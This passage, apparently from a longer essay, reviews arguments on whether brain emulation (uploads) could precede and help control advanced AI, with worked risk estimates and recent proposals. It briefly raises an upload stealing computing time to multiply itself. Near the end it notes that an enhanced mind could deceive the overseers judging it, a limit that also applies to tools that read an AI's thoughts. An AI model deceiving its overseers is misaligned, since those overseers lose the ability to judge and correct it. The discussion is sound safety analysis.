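Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, took up some questions the workshop had set aside. They concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which researchers make the necessary advances. Like Hanson, they thought emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, when slower computers would make its effects more gradual.

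They also suggested, with less confidence, that researchers should scan brains before they fully understand them, because emulations of more people would then exist at the start. If a laboratory had scans of 1,000 people in storage when somebody worked out how to model brain cells, emulations of all of them could start running almost at once. If the models were ready first, copies of the first person scanned might fill the world before anyone scanned a second.

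Eckersley and Sandberg thought a great deal would depend on computer security:

| | If owners can protect their computers | If computers are easy to break into |
|---|---|---|
| Emulations in general | Comparatively safe | More likely to destabilise relations between countries |
| Publishing the methods openly | Makes emulation safer | May make it more dangerous |

Hanson assumes the middle column, since the uploads in his economy have to pay for the computers they run on. If an upload could steal processing time, it could make as many copies as it liked without earning anything. Eckersley and Sandberg saw some reasons to think that people could keep the computers secure, and tentatively recommended open research and free software.

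Slow computers would also make uploads less useful for dealing with AI. This matters for a plan that Anna Salamon had worked on with Carl Shulman and presented in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). She did not expect a world of uploads to last, because emulated researchers could design AI faster than living ones. But they might also design it more carefully. If one project was four years ahead of its rivals and could run its researchers a thousand times faster than normal, they would have 4,000 years to think about safety.

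On computers that could only just run an upload at human speed, the same project would have four years. The uploads that Eckersley and Sandberg considered safest would therefore help least with Salamon's plan, and the most helpful ones would also be the most disruptive.

Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make uploads come first. She thought the pace of computer hardware would be hard to change, and that extra money might help most in the science of how brain cells compute, the most likely bottleneck. But better hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI, and she did not know whether uploads or AI would gain more.

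### Two transitions and two risks

Bostrom examined the same problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 27*, from an online group that read the book together, summarises his three possible reasons for thinking uploads safer than AI, along with his doubts:

- People know more about how human minds behave. But they would know less about how altered ones behave, and engineers might design an AI to be easy to understand.
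- Uploads would inherit human values, though perhaps not reliably.
- The takeoff might be slower, which would give people more time to control it. But that is uncertain, and a slow takeoff is more likely to leave several powerful groups competing with each other.

A slow takeoff is doubtful partly because a brain model with one essential part missing might be useless until the day somebody supplies it.

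Uploads would also not remove the danger from AI, because somebody would probably still build one later. People who choose uploads first therefore face two risky transitions. An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the comparison. Suppose that:

- If AI comes first, there is a 30% risk of catastrophe.
- If uploads come first, they carry a 10% risk.
- When AI follows, it carries a 20% risk, which is lower because the uploads help to control it.

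The chance of surviving both transitions is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. The total risk is 28%, slightly better than going straight to AI.

But nobody can simply choose to have uploads first. They can only fund the research and hope. Suppose it has an even chance of producing uploads, and otherwise gives AI builders enough knowledge of the brain to make a brain-inspired AI, which carries a 40% risk because nobody understands it well. The total is now:

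0.5 × 28% + 0.5 × 40% = 34%

The attempt has made the world more dangerous. With these figures, it would be worth making only if it had at least a five in six chance of producing uploads. Other assumptions change the result just as easily:

| Scenario | Total risk |
|---|---|
| AI first | 30% |
| Uploads first, then AI at 20% | 28% |
| The same, with a 3% risk of war during the extra wait | 30% |
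| Uploads first, but AI is still as dangerous as before | 37% |
| Uploads first, and they cut the later AI risk to 10% | 19% |
| An even chance of uploads or brain-inspired AI | 34% |
| The same, if uploads would cut the later AI risk to 10% | 29.5% |

Most of the case for uploads thus depends on how much they would reduce the second risk. Bostrom thought they might reduce it, because a new AI would have less of an advantage over uploads that were already fast and numerous, and a group that led in emulation might be far enough ahead to develop AI without rushing. He thought emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but he could not tell whether it would reduce the risk overall.

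He thought promoting emulation made more sense for someone who doubted that people could learn to control AI without help, and who worried less about brain-inspired AI or competing powers. It also made more sense if uploads and AI were likely to arrive at about the same time, presumably because a small push could then decide which came first. Anyone who cared mainly about people alive today had a reason to want faster progress in general, since most of those people would otherwise die of old age.

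### Emulation as a safety measure

As AI improved, some people began to propose emulation as a way to cope with it. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan by the researcher known as davidad, who thought that with unlimited funding there might be human uploads before 2040. Other safety plans are meant to slow AI down or make safety researchers more productive, while his was to upload the researchers and run them faster, much as Salamon had suggested. In May 2024 the Foresight Institute brought 60 experts to Berkeley, California, for a workshop on whether emulation and other brain technologies could help keep advanced AI in line with human values. Sandberg was one of its two chairs.

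The 2025 proposals are more modest. Zanichelli and colleagues want long-term funding for start-ups and for focused research organisations, which are teams set up to solve one large technical problem. The field still has no standard test of whether an emulation works, so they want tests that cover how a simulated animal behaves in a body and responds when experimenters disturb it, as well as how well the emulation predicts brain activity. They would start with worms, fish and flies to find out which biological details matter. This work could eventually make human uploads possible, but it would not produce one soon.

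The company Eon states its purpose in the title of *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*. The title describes a world with both uploads and superintelligence, but doesn't require uploads to come first.

Many critics think uploads will arrive too late. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, reports the view that human emulations, if anyone creates them, will probably come in the distant future, after AI has reached human level, or both. One respondent pointed out that parts of Europe's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, had failed to meet their ambitious goals. The survey also mentions that AI could speed up emulation, but uploads developed that way might come too late to use as a safeguard.

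Some supporters accept this. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* proposes avoiding the scan by simulating how a brain grows from an embryo. It predicts that the method will work only if people stop trying to build superintelligence for a long time. That would combine Hanson's wish to hurry uploads with den Otter's wish to delay AI.

Other critics think uploading research could do harm before it does any good, because AI companies could use partial models of the brain long before anyone could copy a whole person. Modellers might be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge by training the model until it did something useful. The model would then become more capable without becoming more like the person, and the inherited human values that made uploads attractive might not survive.

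Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports a more hopeful view. After discussing the problem, Sandberg and Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who promotes emulation, concluded that emulation research would not necessarily help AI very much, since researchers can copy a brain without working out its algorithms. Their argument is more convincing for scanning than for modelling. A wiring diagram reveals little about how a brain learns, but AI builders could learn a great deal from an accurate model of how the brain's connections change with experience.

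Both the danger and the benefit look smaller than they did in 2014, because AI has advanced so far without detailed models of the brain. Suppose new brain research would no longer make AI more dangerous, so that a failed attempt leaves the risk at 30%. Suppose too that an emulation programme has only a 5% chance of producing uploads in time. The total risk is then 0.05 × 28% + 0.95 × 30% = 29.9%, so the programme reduces the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point.

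### The old list members meet again

On 9 January 2026 More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky discussed AI at an online event organised by Vita-More's Human+ AI Project. The invitation (Vita-More 2025, in *AI and Human Change*) described them as longtime friends who did not expect to agree. Yudkowsky wanted a global halt to the development of human-level AI. More defended his "proactionary principle", which favours progress through informed risk-taking, and Vita-More wanted people to adapt as machine intelligence grew.

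The fullest written account of what they said about emulation is Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned digest of the recording. According to the digest, Yudkowsky imagined a treaty in which the United States and China agreed that nobody would build AI. If North Korea broke it, the two countries would bomb its data centres with conventional weapons.

In 1999 he had told den Otter that this kind of thing could not work. His new plan partly answers that objection, because it would apply to every country and he also wants controls on dangerous biotechnology, so that stopping one technology does not leave another running. More objected that only an extremely powerful government could enforce such a ban, and that such a government would itself be a threat. He also said people were dying of ageing, which advanced AI might cure. Sandberg thought treaties could be surprisingly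 effective, but that AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons because it keeps getting smaller and more efficient.

Sandberg still saw emulation as another way to reach superintelligence. It would be slow, messy and expensive, but AI was bringing down the cost of computing, and emulation would produce human minds with human values, at least at first.

Yudkowsky was more receptive to this than he seemed in his 1999 messages. He imagined a hundred uploads who were all "extremely paranoid". They would alter one of the group, watch what happened, and slowly become more intelligent until they were clever enough to make AI safe. He said that many people start out friendly, and that it is possible to tell whether someone has really become more intelligent, but he did not think anyone could tell whether a well-behaved AI would stay friendly as it grew.

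This need not contradict the scepticism that Mindplex reported, since he could trust enhanced humans while distrusting any AI they merged with.

In 1999 he had worried that an upload who damaged its own mind might be unable to notice. The hundred uploads would avoid that problem, because the other 99 could judge the result with unaltered minds. But once the altered upload became cleverer than they were, it might be able to deceive them. He makes the same objection to relying on tools that read an AI's thoughts. The uploads would have to make very small changes and wait a long time after each one, while everyone outside kept to the treaty.
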